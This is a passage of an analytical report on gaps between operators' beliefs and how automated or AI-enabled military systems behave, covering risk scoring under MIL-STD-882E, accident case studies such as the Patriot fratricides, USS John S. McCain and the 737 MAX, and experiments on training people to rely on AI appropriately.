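The programme should probably judge gaps by severity first. Every safety-critical gap should get a remedy, or an authorised official should formally accept the risk. The programme can then use expected loss to decide which safety-critical gaps to tackle first and to rank the remaining gaps. In the example, it would have to deal with the friendly-fire gap even though the ignored advice causes a higher expected loss.

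### Harmless gaps and excessive caution

Some gaps need no remedy. Suppose 90% of the crews believe the adviser saves its log at the end of each shift, when it actually saves continuously. They are wrong thousands of times a year, but nothing they do depends on this belief, so a and the expected loss are both zero. Testers should record the gap anyway, because a later change in procedure could make it matter.

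Ignoring the gun advice is under-reliance, and it is performance-critical if the wasted missiles could leave the base short of missiles. In a defensive system, under-reliance can also be safety-critical. Suppose the crews expect false alarms in heavy rain, when the adviser in fact works well, so they wait to see a drone before they fire. If this situation arises 20 times a year, with w at 40%, a at 50% and u at 25%, one drone a year gets through. If it hits a building where people are sleeping, the result is Catastrophic.

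If commanders count that loss as 300 interceptors too, this gap causes ten times the loss of the friendly-fire gap. Telling crews to be more careful with the adviser would make the delays worse.

### Entering a gap under MIL-STD-882E

The Department of Defense standard requires programmes to look for hazards in the interfaces between people and the system, and to consider users' knowledge, skills and abilities. A mental model gap therefore belongs in the hazard tracking system, the record that follows each hazard from discovery to acceptance. For the friendly-fire gap, the entry could read:

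- Hazard: the crew may engage an aircraft that the adviser has not identified.
- Causal factor: the adviser always gives a label, and the crew believes that it withholds one when there is no identification signal.
- Mishap: the loss of a friendly aircraft and its crew.
- Severity: Catastrophic.

"Operator error" would be a poor causal factor because it does not tell anyone what to fix.

The team then chooses a probability level and reads the risk from a matrix. The standard describes each level both for a single item and for a whole fleet. These are the fleet versions:

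| Probability over the life of the fleet | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: happens continuously | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: happens frequently | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: happens several times | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: unlikely, but reasonable to expect | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
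| Improbable: unlikely, but possible | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

At 0.1 events a year, a fleet in service for 20 years would shoot down about two friendly aircraft. That frequency falls between Remote and Occasional, so the risk is Serious or High. Either way, a representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts the risk.

A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that can no longer occur. Training and warnings cannot move a mishap to that level, and the standard generally ranks design changes above training.

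The ignored gun advice doesn't fit the standard easily, because the standard defines a mishap by unintended injury, damage or loss, and the crew fires the missile on purpose. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adapts the standard's definitions so that harm includes damage to mission outcomes. Under these definitions, if an interceptor cost $400,000, each wasted one would be a Marginal loss. At 54 wasted interceptors a year, the risk would be Serious, which could put it level with the friendly-fire gap.

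The standard has changed little since 2012. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes Change 1, issued in September 2023, which added a definition of civilian harm that covers casualties and damage to civilian property. This definition makes it harder to exclude a strike on a school bus from the standard on the grounds that the crew meant to fire. The changes Hales lists do not affect the severity or probability tables.

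A fuller revision may follow. According to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024, but a new edition still needed approval. Change 1 was still in use in May 2026, when a local safety supplement from the Department of the Air Force, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), referred to its risk matrix.

### How much control the software has

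The Department of Defense standard treats software separately because the probability that a software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine. Instead of estimating it, the team combines severity with how much control the software has. There are five control categories:

1. Autonomous software controls hazardous equipment, and nobody can reliably step in to prevent a mishap.
2. Semi-autonomous software controls such equipment but leaves time for independent safeguards to work, or displays information on which an operator must act at once to prevent a mishap.
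3. Redundant fault-tolerant software needs someone or something else to complete its commands, or informs critical decisions, and the system has several independent safeguards.
4. Influential software informs an operator's decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap.
5. Software with no safety impact does none of these things.

The combination gives an index from 1 to 5 that sets the minimum analysis and testing. If the worst result is Catastrophic, the first two categories get index 1, the third gets index 2 and the fourth gets index 3.

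If the system has few independent safeguards besides the crew, the gap is a good reason to move the air-defence adviser from the third category to the second. The third seems to fit because a crew member has to fire the weapon, but a crew that mistakes a guess for an identification is not an independent safeguard. In the second category, the programme would have to analyse the code as well as the requirements, architecture and design, and would still have to do in-depth safety testing. If it skipped any of this work, it would have to record the risk as High, and the programme manager would have to choose between paying for the work and seeking formal acceptance of the risk.

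Because code analysis reveals little about a neural network, the safety testing should include prediction tests with representative operators.

### Mission-based risk assessment

The Department of Defense manual on operational testing requires test strategies to draw on a mission-based risk assessment. The department's instruction defines this as a structured process for evaluating and reducing risks to missions, using numbers, judgement and realistic scenarios. The programme's test working group carries out the assessment, and the results help to decide how much testing the system needs. Performance-critical gaps, such as the ignored gun advice, clearly belong in this assessment because it deals with risks to missions.

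*Mission Based Risk Assessment (MBRA)*, Brunton and Saunders's briefing from the Pentagon's operational test office, describes a version called FRAMERS, which adapts STPA to mission-critical functions. After the STPA analysis, the team plays out scenarios in wargames or simulations, assesses the risk to the mission, and prioritises design improvements and test scenarios.

In the control diagram, a mental model gap would be a hazardous state in which the crew believes the adviser has identified the aircraft when it has only guessed. The team could then write a scenario with a night raid, a broken transponder and 20 seconds to decide. The briefing concentrates on enemy attacks, so the team would have to add operators' beliefs itself.

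Brunton and Saunders also show how small risks can combine. A directed-energy weapon warms a patch of an aircraft's skin, a heat-seeking missile would normally struggle to lock on, and a cyberattack delays the aircraft's internal communications by a second. Each risk is low, but together they could destroy the aircraft. The risk remains even without intelligence that an enemy has planned such an attack.

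The friendly-fire gap could grow in the same way. If jamming silenced many friendly transponders, N might rise from 10 to 100. If the enemy attacked at the same time, crews would have less time for a second check, and u might rise from 20% to 60%. The expected number of friendly aircraft lost would rise from 0.1 to 3 a year, even though neither the crews' beliefs nor the adviser had changed.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.99* (2024), which covers survivability and lethality testing, requires teams to repeat the assessment for each acquisition decision. Later tests must address any changes the updated assessment identifies, such as new threats, tactics or software releases. The figures for each gap also need updating for these changes.

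### Are the numbers too precise?

One could object that the figure of 0.1 friendly aircraft a year is the product of four guesses. New AI systems have little history to base estimates on, and an update can make that history irrelevant. Officials may also trust a precise figure more than they should.

A range may be enough to make the decision, even though the objection is right about single figures. Suppose the team can say only that N is between 5 and 20, w between 10% and 40%, a between 10% and 50%, and u between 10% and 40%. The result is then between 0.005 and 1.6 aircraft lost a year. Even the lowest figure means about a 10% chance of losing an aircraft over 20 years, which is far above one in a million, the usual ceiling for Improbable under the Department of Defense standard. The risk is therefore Serious or High across the whole range, so the programme has to act.

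If one lost aircraft counts as 300 interceptors, the expected loss is between 1.5 and 480 interceptors a year, so the team can't tell whether it is above or below the 54 lost through ignored advice. The most uncertain factor is how often crews act on the false belief, which makes it a good thing to test next. A few simulated missions with a silent friendly aircraft would narrow that estimate.

When the team has no data on a factor, it can set that factor to 1, as safety analysts traditionally do for software failures they haven't analysed. If the risk is still acceptable, the missing data don't matter. The team can also rank some gaps without figures. If one gap arises more often than another, misleads more operators, is harder to correct and does more damage, it should come first. For gaps that are worse in some ways and better in others, the team can use verbal probability levels, which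 the Department of Defense standard allows when data are lacking.

Whichever method it uses, the team should show which factors it measured, which it took from logs and which it estimated. An official could then see that the 20% figure for wrong expectations came from a prediction test, while the figure of 10 silent aircraft a year was an estimate.

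## What happened in accidents where operators misunderstood automation?

The air-defence crews in the example above are fictional, but real crews have shot down friendly aircraft after trusting a wrong label. US Army crews operating the Patriot missile system did so twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 2017, the crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain lost track of which console controlled the steering, and the ship hit a tanker. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The organisations responsible then had to decide how much to change the machine and how much to change what people knew about it.

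### Patriot: a system that crews learned to trust

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, and its software classifies each track. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise every shot. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it.

John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who worked on Patriot from the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot watches lower and busier airspace, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes are much more likely. Early studies found automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and when the army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use that mode.

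This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the army came home very confident in the system.

By 2003, Patriot units were teaching crews to react fast, fire early and not question the system, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). (MANPRINT is the army's human systems integration programme.) Users believed that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

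### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis, summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. Several problems had combined:

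- The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad because they had to cover missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado did not answer the battery's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, to which a friendly aircraft replies with a code. The inquiry thought a power failure the most likely reason.
- The battery had not loaded a second, simpler set of codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had no data link to its headquarters and could not see the full air picture.
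- The crew had trained on generic threats and had not learned to identify false alarms.

The Patriot crew wrongly believed the aircraft was a missile because it was labelled as one, and the airmen wrongly believed their aircraft was identifying itself as friendly. Better training for the Patriot crew could not have corrected the airmen's belief. The cockpit might not have shown the power failure, so the head of RAF Strike Command recommended changing the warning to cover every kind of IFF failure.

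The inquiry said the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley's 2007 report gives less than 10 seconds. A crew might manage a second check in a minute but could barely read the label in 10 seconds. The inquiry found no fault with the soldiers, although it thought the software might have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado, some units began keeping their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode without firing, which gave commanders a second look at each target. But this changed what it meant to make a launcher ready:

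| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | Cannot fire | Waits for an operator to authorise the shot |
| Automatic mode | Cannot fire | Fires unless an operator stops it |

Early in April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters wanted to prepare for a possible shot and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to look for a missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

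The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what that would lead to. This is the same mode confusion that Sarter and Woods found among airline pilots, and it arose from a safety measure that units had adopted during the war. A check like Rushby's could have found the mismatch, since there were only four combinations of mode and launcher status to compare.

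An army board recommended a reprimand because the director had enough information to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight and thinks the crews in both shootdowns did what the army had trained them to do.

### Two in eleven

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were fratricides (attacks on their own side). In *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, Ding (2024) counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements. In the third, an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to the aircraft.

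The two errors made up 18% of Patriot's engagements because there were so few enemy missiles. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had still made only two errors, they would have been about 0.2% of the engagements. The 18% is therefore not the share of aircraft that the software misclassified. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defence secretary, reports that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties.

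Trusting Patriot without question might have been reasonable in a mass missile attack. In Iraq, where friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, a target that Patriot labelled a missile was much more likely to be something else. The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software were poorly suited to these conditions.

### What the tests had shown

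Before the war, the army had seen in several operational tests that Patriot's automated logic could misclassify targets. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and operators did not learn of it through their training, tactics or procedures. Ding cites Paul Scharre's account that the tests had specifically shown that the system could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. Training exercises had also shown that the IFF system performed poorly, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

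Tests were less likely to reveal what happened in the second shootdown. Ding explains that when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile tracks. But according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, the initial operational test of the newest version had only one flight simulator, so it could test only one battery at a time. A year later, DOT&E wrote that battalion-level testing needed realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

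### How "training issue" came to mean that nobody fixed it

After the shootdowns, an army manager responsible for Patriot asked how 20 years of human factors work had missed these problems. Hawley and colleagues reviewed the old assessments and test reports and found that many of the problems had begun to appear in earlier tests. They were usually dismissed as isolated training issues that the army could fix later, and the army never addressed most of them.

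Part of the explanation was that different people were responsible for different kinds of fault. When a test found a fault in equipment or software, the programme manager had to produce a "get well" plan, and an independent evaluator monitored its progress. When a test found a fault in training, the evaluator could notify the commands responsible for training, but judged that it had no authority to require a plan from them. Classifying a problem as a training issue therefore removed it from the system that tracked repairs.

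The tests also gave human performance little weight. Assessors relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews, although operators new to a system often do not know what they are missing. The army classed soldiers' performance as a matter of supportability and assumed, without ever testing it, that operators could compensate for Patriot's classification errors.

This suggests that a test team recommending training should find out who will provide it and when someone will retest the operators. It doesn't show that training was the wrong remedy, because in most cases nobody tried it.

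### Restriction, redesign and retraining

As a first remedy after the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the field, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This removed the immediate danger to friendly aircraft, but permission could often take longer than a ballistic missile took to arrive. According to Hawley, the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles needed shooting down, so the restriction did no visible harm. The Air Force still had the authority to approve Patriot shots in 2017.

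The Defense Science Board called for lasting fixes to both design and training. It wanted changes to software and displays that would give operators more control over engagements, and training in confusing situations, with surprises the crews hadn't been briefed on. The Army Research Laboratory had reached much the same view a month earlier.

The army started with a software upgrade, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), which dealt with many of the faults found in Iraq. It also added a Fire Coordination Center at battalion level, where a larger team with a fuller air picture would make the firing decisions previously made by two people in a van.

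A later change, called Weapon Safe, dealt more directly with the mistake in the second shootdown. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), also by Hawley, explains that Weapon Safe had the same effect as putting launchers on standby, without the drawbacks. When it is on, the operator must explicitly approve each engagement, so preparing to fire and firing are separate steps.

### The same errors in the PDB-6 test

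When the army tested PDB-6 in 2006, crews had many of the same difficulties as in Iraq. According to Hawley, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost tracks and broken network links, were still all too frequent.

The test could not show that the redesign had failed, because testers could not tell how far the errors came from the new software and how far from crews who had not learned to use it. The unit taking part had completed its training events without reaching the required standard. Its instructors had concentrated on getting through the events and gave poor feedback, and the unit did not focus enough on fighting an air battle.

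During the test, planners also rewrote parts of the script to work around what the crews could not do. This kept the test going but hid the information it was supposed to provide. The evaluators did reach one useful conclusion, that PDB-6 demanded more of operators than the army's training standard provided.

Hawley and colleagues came under great pressure to support releasing the software on the promise that problems would be fixed later. The request for conditional release mostly left out the human performance and training problems, even though an Army board had judged that similar problems contributed to the deaths in 2003.

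### What had changed by 2017

Hawley's team found that each design change altered how crews used the system and so added something new to teach. The team had expected better controls to reduce the need for training, and was mildly surprised by how closely design and training fixes depended on each other.

The team and the Air Defense School built a demonstration course to develop expertise through deliberate practice, and tried it with soldiers from a working Patriot unit. The results were good, and units could then buy the extra training equipment. But the army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team thought was the most important part. In comments on a later Patriot test, the director of operational testing said the system still required more expertise than the training standard provided.

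In 2017, Hawley said the most important change since the shootdowns was the army's acceptance that Patriot is sometimes wrong. Firing decisions had more oversight, and trainees practised incidents like those of 2003 and learned how to question a classification. However, courses were not much longer, and the army still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when crews met situations they had not trained for.

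That is roughly what we would expect if crews had learned to recognise particular failures without learning how the system works. Most of the evidence comes from one insider, though an unusually well-informed one, and much of the underlying material is classified.

### Aegis: a navy that trusts people more

Like Patriot, the Navy's Aegis system tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire without a human decision. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the Army and Navy used the two systems. Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, while Navy training and doctrine favoured human decisions. Several qualified sailors could work on identifying a single track, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the IFF equipment might be faulty.

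Operators who distrusted automation still made serious mistakes. In July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending like an attacking fighter. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had received intelligence warning of an attack.

Ding argues that the display made the crew's mistake easier to make, though the usual explanation is that they saw what they expected to see. The display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work it out by comparing altitudes from different moments. Matt Jaffe, a contractor engineer who had served on ships with earlier systems, had argued fiercely for such an indicator in the 1970s. Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number without alerting the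 crew. When they asked about the old number, they may have received data on a US aircraft that was landing.

The tests had been too easy to expose such problems. Government auditors, who finished their interviews on Aegis a few months before the shootdown, found that test threats always came from a predictable area and that crews could tell when to expect one because other aircraft left the range.

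A more recent case looks more like Patriot. Late on 21 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s in the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. Both aviators in the destroyed aircraft ejected and survived. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's investigation blamed, among other things, an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and the Link 16 data network were working properly. Both had been failing for weeks, and Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. Observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had already landed.

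The investigation also criticised the crew for relying too much on information from the ship's technology, but put most of the blame on the captain, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Task & Purpose reports that the investigation found faults in both the identification equipment and the crew's training. A public U.S. Navy summary mentions too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the strike group, but not the faulty equipment.

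Even when doctrine favours human decisions, operators evidently still need a reliable way to learn that their information has failed. The comparison between the services is otherwise loose, because the Vincennes, the Gettysburg and the Patriot batteries faced different threats with different equipment.

### USS John S. McCain: who was steering?

The McCain's bridge had touchscreens for steering and thrust. On 21 August 2017, the ship was in crowded waters near Singapore when the captain decided that one sailor should steer while another controlled the engines from the next console. The crew meant to transfer only thrust control to that console, but they accidentally transferred steering too. The helmsman, whose console no longer steered the ship, reported a loss of steering.

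In fact the rudder still worked, but it was controlled from the other console. When the crew tried to slow down, they slowed only one of the two propellers because the throttles were not linked on the screen. The ship turned in front of the oil tanker Alnic MC, and ten sailors died in the collision.

The bridge system was in a backup mode that allowed different stations to take over steering and removed some safeguards. Ding reports that the captain had got used to this mode partly because some automated functions had been hard to understand in sea trials. Sailors also regularly switched off the touchscreen to avoid moving the rudder by accident, and ignored fault messages they found hard to interpret. A test team watching this would have had good reason to ask the crew what they thought the system was doing.

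The Navy had not consulted its own human factors engineers when it modernised the system. Replacing mechanical throttles with touchscreens also went against Defense Department design standards.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the touchscreen design made the crew's errors more likely. Investigators also found that the crew had too little training on the system. The sailors on watch were acutely fatigued, but even a well-rested crew might have struggled to learn how the controls worked because the technical documentation was poor.

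The Navy first dismissed the ship's top officers. It later surveyed crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, and in August 2019 it announced that it would add physical throttles and simplify the touchscreens. A physical throttle lets sailors see and feel how much power each engine is set to deliver. The Navy also expanded ship-handling training for junior officers.

Ding sees no evidence that the redesign will involve users. That seems too harsh, since the survey helped bring the throttles back. But the survey came about a decade after the Navy announced the contract, and Ding gives no evidence on whether crews make fewer errors with the new controls.

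### Boeing 737 MAX: pilots who didn't know

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX to help keep it stable. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, the software adjusted the tail to push the nose down. The original pilot manuals did not mention MCAS, so pilots expected the aircraft to handle like earlier 737s.

On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The MCAS software pushed the nose down, and did so again after the pilots corrected it. The two crashes killed 346 people. The same thing had happened to the Lion Air aircraft the day before its crash, but that crew switched off the electric trim motor that MCAS used and landed safely.

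Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unintended MCAS movement and respond with a procedure they already knew. It had tested these movements in a simulator, but without the sensor failure that would cause them in flight. In a real failure, pilots also had to deal with a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. Kahn and colleagues cite the NTSB's finding that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed and did not match Boeing's assumptions.

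Boeing also had a mental model gap, because it wrongly predicted how pilots would behave and based its safety assessment on that prediction. Its simulator trials left out the workload of a real failure, as a prediction test in a quiet room would.

Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first responded to the Lion Air crash by reminding pilots of the procedure for switching off the electric trim. Knowing the procedure was not enough for the Ethiopian crew four months later. They switched the electric trim off but could not move the tail far enough by hand. They appear to have switched it on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

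Regulators then grounded the aircraft. The FAA allowed it to return in November 2020 but required changes to both its design and pilot training. MCAS now compares two sensors and activates only once for each high-nose event, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the controls. Pilots also had to complete simulator training before flying the aircraft. Because the design and training changes took effect together, researchers cannot tell from the aircraft's later record how much each contributed.

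### Why the design is often hard to change

Ding argues that military accidents like these begin years earlier, in how the military buys software. Under the usual "waterfall" method, contractors write the requirements, design the system, build it, and only then test it with users. By then the money is spent and the basic design is hard to change. Jaffe recalled that for Aegis, the Navy reviewed the written requirements and then came back for one meeting of a few hours.

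According to Ding, late feedback lets confusing interfaces survive, gives developers fewer chances to learn how people will really use the system, and leaves known problems in place because fixing them costs too much. In 1991, for example, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The cause was a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran without a restart. Developers knew about the error and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they had the wrong mental model of the operators and did not expect units to leave the computer on for so long.

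The argument also helps explain why Patriot's problems became "training issues". If users first try a system when its design is practically fixed, training may be the only remedy left, whether or not it can work. Any rule for choosing between training and design fixes therefore depends on finding the gap while the design can still change.

As a contrast, Ding describes planning software from Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that repeatedly tests its tools with users as it develops them. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the software struggled with the number of flights, and the team fixed it within 12 hours using feedback from the people planning them. This shows that close contact with users makes repairs faster, but one success over 17 days with an aircraft scheduling tool is weak evidence that such contact would prevent a shootdown.

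Early feedback also has limits. Ding accepts that users cannot foresee every situation, and the false missile tracks would have been hard for anyone to predict. Hawley adds that human factors specialists give better advice once a prototype exists, so asking users to comment on written requirements will not achieve much. Users need a prototype to try while engineers can still change it. It also matters which users try it. Boeing's test pilots flew the 737 MAX long before airline pilots did, but they were a "golden crew", more skilled than typical airline pilots.

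### How far the cases carry over to AI

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Test reports contain many problems that never kill anyone, and an investigator who knows about a fatal accident can pick out the problem that caused it. But some warnings were given before the accidents, such as Hawley's 1992 paper on the dangers of automating air defence. A member of the army's investigating team later said that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003.

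Looking only at accidents creates another bias. Patriot and Aegis crews have operated their systems for decades, mostly without shooting at their own side, and some of them must have held the same false beliefs without any harm. The accidents therefore cannot show how often a gap leads to a death, or whether a different remedy would have prevented one. Testing remedies requires experiments that compare trained and untrained operators, or old and new designs.

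The automation in these cases mostly followed rules that engineers had written. People would probably behave similarly with AI, since a crew can become too trusting after a run of successes whether the software follows written rules or learned ones. The repairs are less applicable to AI. Engineers could narrow Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile to the types present in Iraq, then read the new criteria to check them. A neural network has no such list to edit, so engineers would usually have to retrain and retest it, and the new version might make mistakes in different situations.

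## What can training fix?

Engineers often can't correct a learned system quickly, so a test team that finds a gap may have to start with the people who use it. A decision to give operators "more training" leaves a lot open, because different kinds of training change different things. For the school bus classifier, trainers could try any of these:

| Training | What it is meant to change | Example |
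|---|---|---|
| Explain how the system works | The rule operators use to predict its behaviour | "It always gives its best guess" |
| Tell operators where it fails | Their boundary awareness | "It is often wrong about half-hidden vehicles" |
| Let them experience failures | How closely they check it | An exercise in which the classifier mislabels two vehicles without warning |
| Practise hard cases with feedback | Whether they use their knowledge under pressure | A night mission with 20 seconds to decide, and an expert's review afterwards |

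Most experiments on these methods used students, drivers or paid online workers. The evidence about soldiers comes mainly from researchers who watched Patriot crews train.

### Explaining how the system works

A good explanation lets operators predict how the system will behave in situations they haven't been shown. Once they know that the classifier always picks from a fixed list, they can predict how it will handle a bus, a tractor or a fairground ride. The school bus is an easy case for training because one sentence can correct the operators' mistaken belief.

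Researchers have studied explanations of adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a set speed and slows it to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Hungund, Pai and Pradhan (2024) point out in *Does training improve users' mental models about adaptive cruise control?* that many drivers know little about such systems. In *Advanced vehicle technology*, a simulator study of 78 drivers, the drivers with more accurate mental models looked at the road ahead more often early in the drive. Better understanding may therefore change what people do as well as what they can say about the system.

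It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the explanation. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The impact of drivers mental models of advanced vehicle technologies* compared 39 drivers who were given detailed information with 39 who were given only basic instructions. But the researchers had first screened the drivers for experience with cruise control and then used a questionnaire to sort them into the two groups. The better-informed group might therefore have driven differently from the other group even without the extra information.

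Drivers also learn by using the system. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Fact Sheet Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022) reports that drivers' understanding improved over their first six months of owning a car with it, mostly because they learned more about its limits. Training soldiers this way would be dangerous, because they would be discovering a weapon's limits while using it.

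### Telling operators where it fails

Operators may know that a classifier's outputs are guesses but not know when those guesses are bad. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested short descriptions of how accurate an AI is on a particular kind of case. The study recruited 225 online workers to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. In each task, a third of the participants worked alone, a third saw an AI's answers, and a third saw both the AI's answers and, beside the difficult cases, a description such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

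The AI was a mock-up, which let the researchers control its errors. Each participant judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, but on only 2 of the 5 in one difficult group and 1 of the 5 in another.

On the review and bird tasks, people with the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone. They did no better on satellite images, where people working alone were already about 90% accurate. They did not score significantly higher overall on any task than people who saw the AI's answers without descriptions. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

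The descriptions helped most with two kinds of woodpecker that the AI confused. People who saw only the AI's answers identified these birds less accurately than people working alone, and adding the descriptions eliminated this loss of accuracy. Participants could tell the birds apart once they knew not to trust the AI.

On the difficult reviews, the descriptions made no significant difference. Each review had only two possible answers, so participants told that the AI was right 20% of the time could have reversed its answer and expected to be right 80% of the time. They evidently didn't do this consistently, and Cabrera and colleagues suspect they didn't know how to act on the warning. A warning about the classifier should therefore include an action, such as "treat any label on a half-hidden vehicle as unknown and ask for a second view".

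Cabrera and colleagues also found that people given descriptions tended to rely more on the AI when no description appeared. That was sensible in the experiment, because the AI was 95% accurate on those cases. Military operators might also take the absence of a warning as a sign that the system works well, even in conditions that nobody has tested.

The descriptions appeared on the screen at the moment of decision, so participants didn't have to remember them. A briefing given three months earlier would probably help less.

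### Letting an algorithm choose the lessons

A system may fail in hundreds of ways, and trainers have time to teach only a few. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed an algorithm that chooses lessons by how much they would improve people's decisions. It works as follows:

1. People do the task alone and then with the AI, without training. This gives the researchers data on when people are right and when they already rely on the AI.
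2. Software converts each picture or text into a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together.
3. The software searches for a cluster of cases in which one piece of advice, either "use the AI's answer" or "ignore it", would prevent the most errors. Most cases in the cluster must call for the same advice, and the cluster can't be too small or too large.
4. It adds that cluster to the lessons and searches again, counting only the errors that the earlier lessons would leave.
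5. A language model describes each cluster in words. The software then finds cases outside the cluster that fit the description and cases inside that don't, and the language model uses them to write a better one.

The value of a lesson in step 3 is the number of errors people make now minus the number they would make if they followed the advice. If people make 50 errors on 200 pictures of empty roads at night because they ignore the AI, and would make 20 if they used its answers, the lesson has a value of 30. If the AI does badly on another 200 pictures but people already ignore it there, a lesson about those pictures has no value. The algorithm therefore looks for harmful gaps in people's expectations, and a list of the AI's worst failures would be a poor substitute.

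In training, each person judges a case from a cluster and finds out whether they and the AI were right. They then see the description, the advice and more examples. At the end they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tried this with people looking for traffic lights in blurred pictures of roads. Each group had 50 people, and each person judged 20 pictures. People using the AI without the lessons were right 77.2% of the time, slightly below the AI alone at 79%. Those who took the lessons were right 82.6% of the time and decided faster. Given the reported uncertainty, the gain is probably between 2 and 9 percentage points.

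Both groups had already read a card listing the AI's accuracy on several kinds of picture, so the lessons improved on telling people where it fails. Another group practised with feedback on examples chosen by a different method, without the descriptions. They scored 80.4%, not significantly better than the group that had no lessons.

The same method did not help people answering multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5, who scored 74.4% with lessons and 75.0% without. Mozannar and colleagues point out that the model was far better at the questions than the participants, who scored 53% alone. They also note that its explanations sometimes included signs of uncertainty, which already helped people spot bad answers. GPT-3.5 is a very old model, but people who can't judge an answer themselves will have much the same difficulty with a newer one.

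Even a perfectly regular pattern of AI errors can be hard to teach. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) describes an earlier experiment with a simulated AI that was always right about some topics and always wrong about others. An algorithm chose nine example questions, on the assumption that people treat a new question like a similar one they have seen and otherwise follow their old habits. Trainees answered each example, received feedback and wrote down the lesson in their own words.

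Only 25 of the 50 trainees wrote the right lessons. Others generalised too far, for instance deciding that the AI was good with "people" when it was good only with musicians. On 15 new questions, trainees with the right lessons scored 62.8 out of 100 for how closely their answers matched the correct ones, and the rest scored 53.5. The first group may already have been more careful, and even they often ignored their own advice. Trainers should therefore state the pattern outright and use a prediction test to find out who has learned it.

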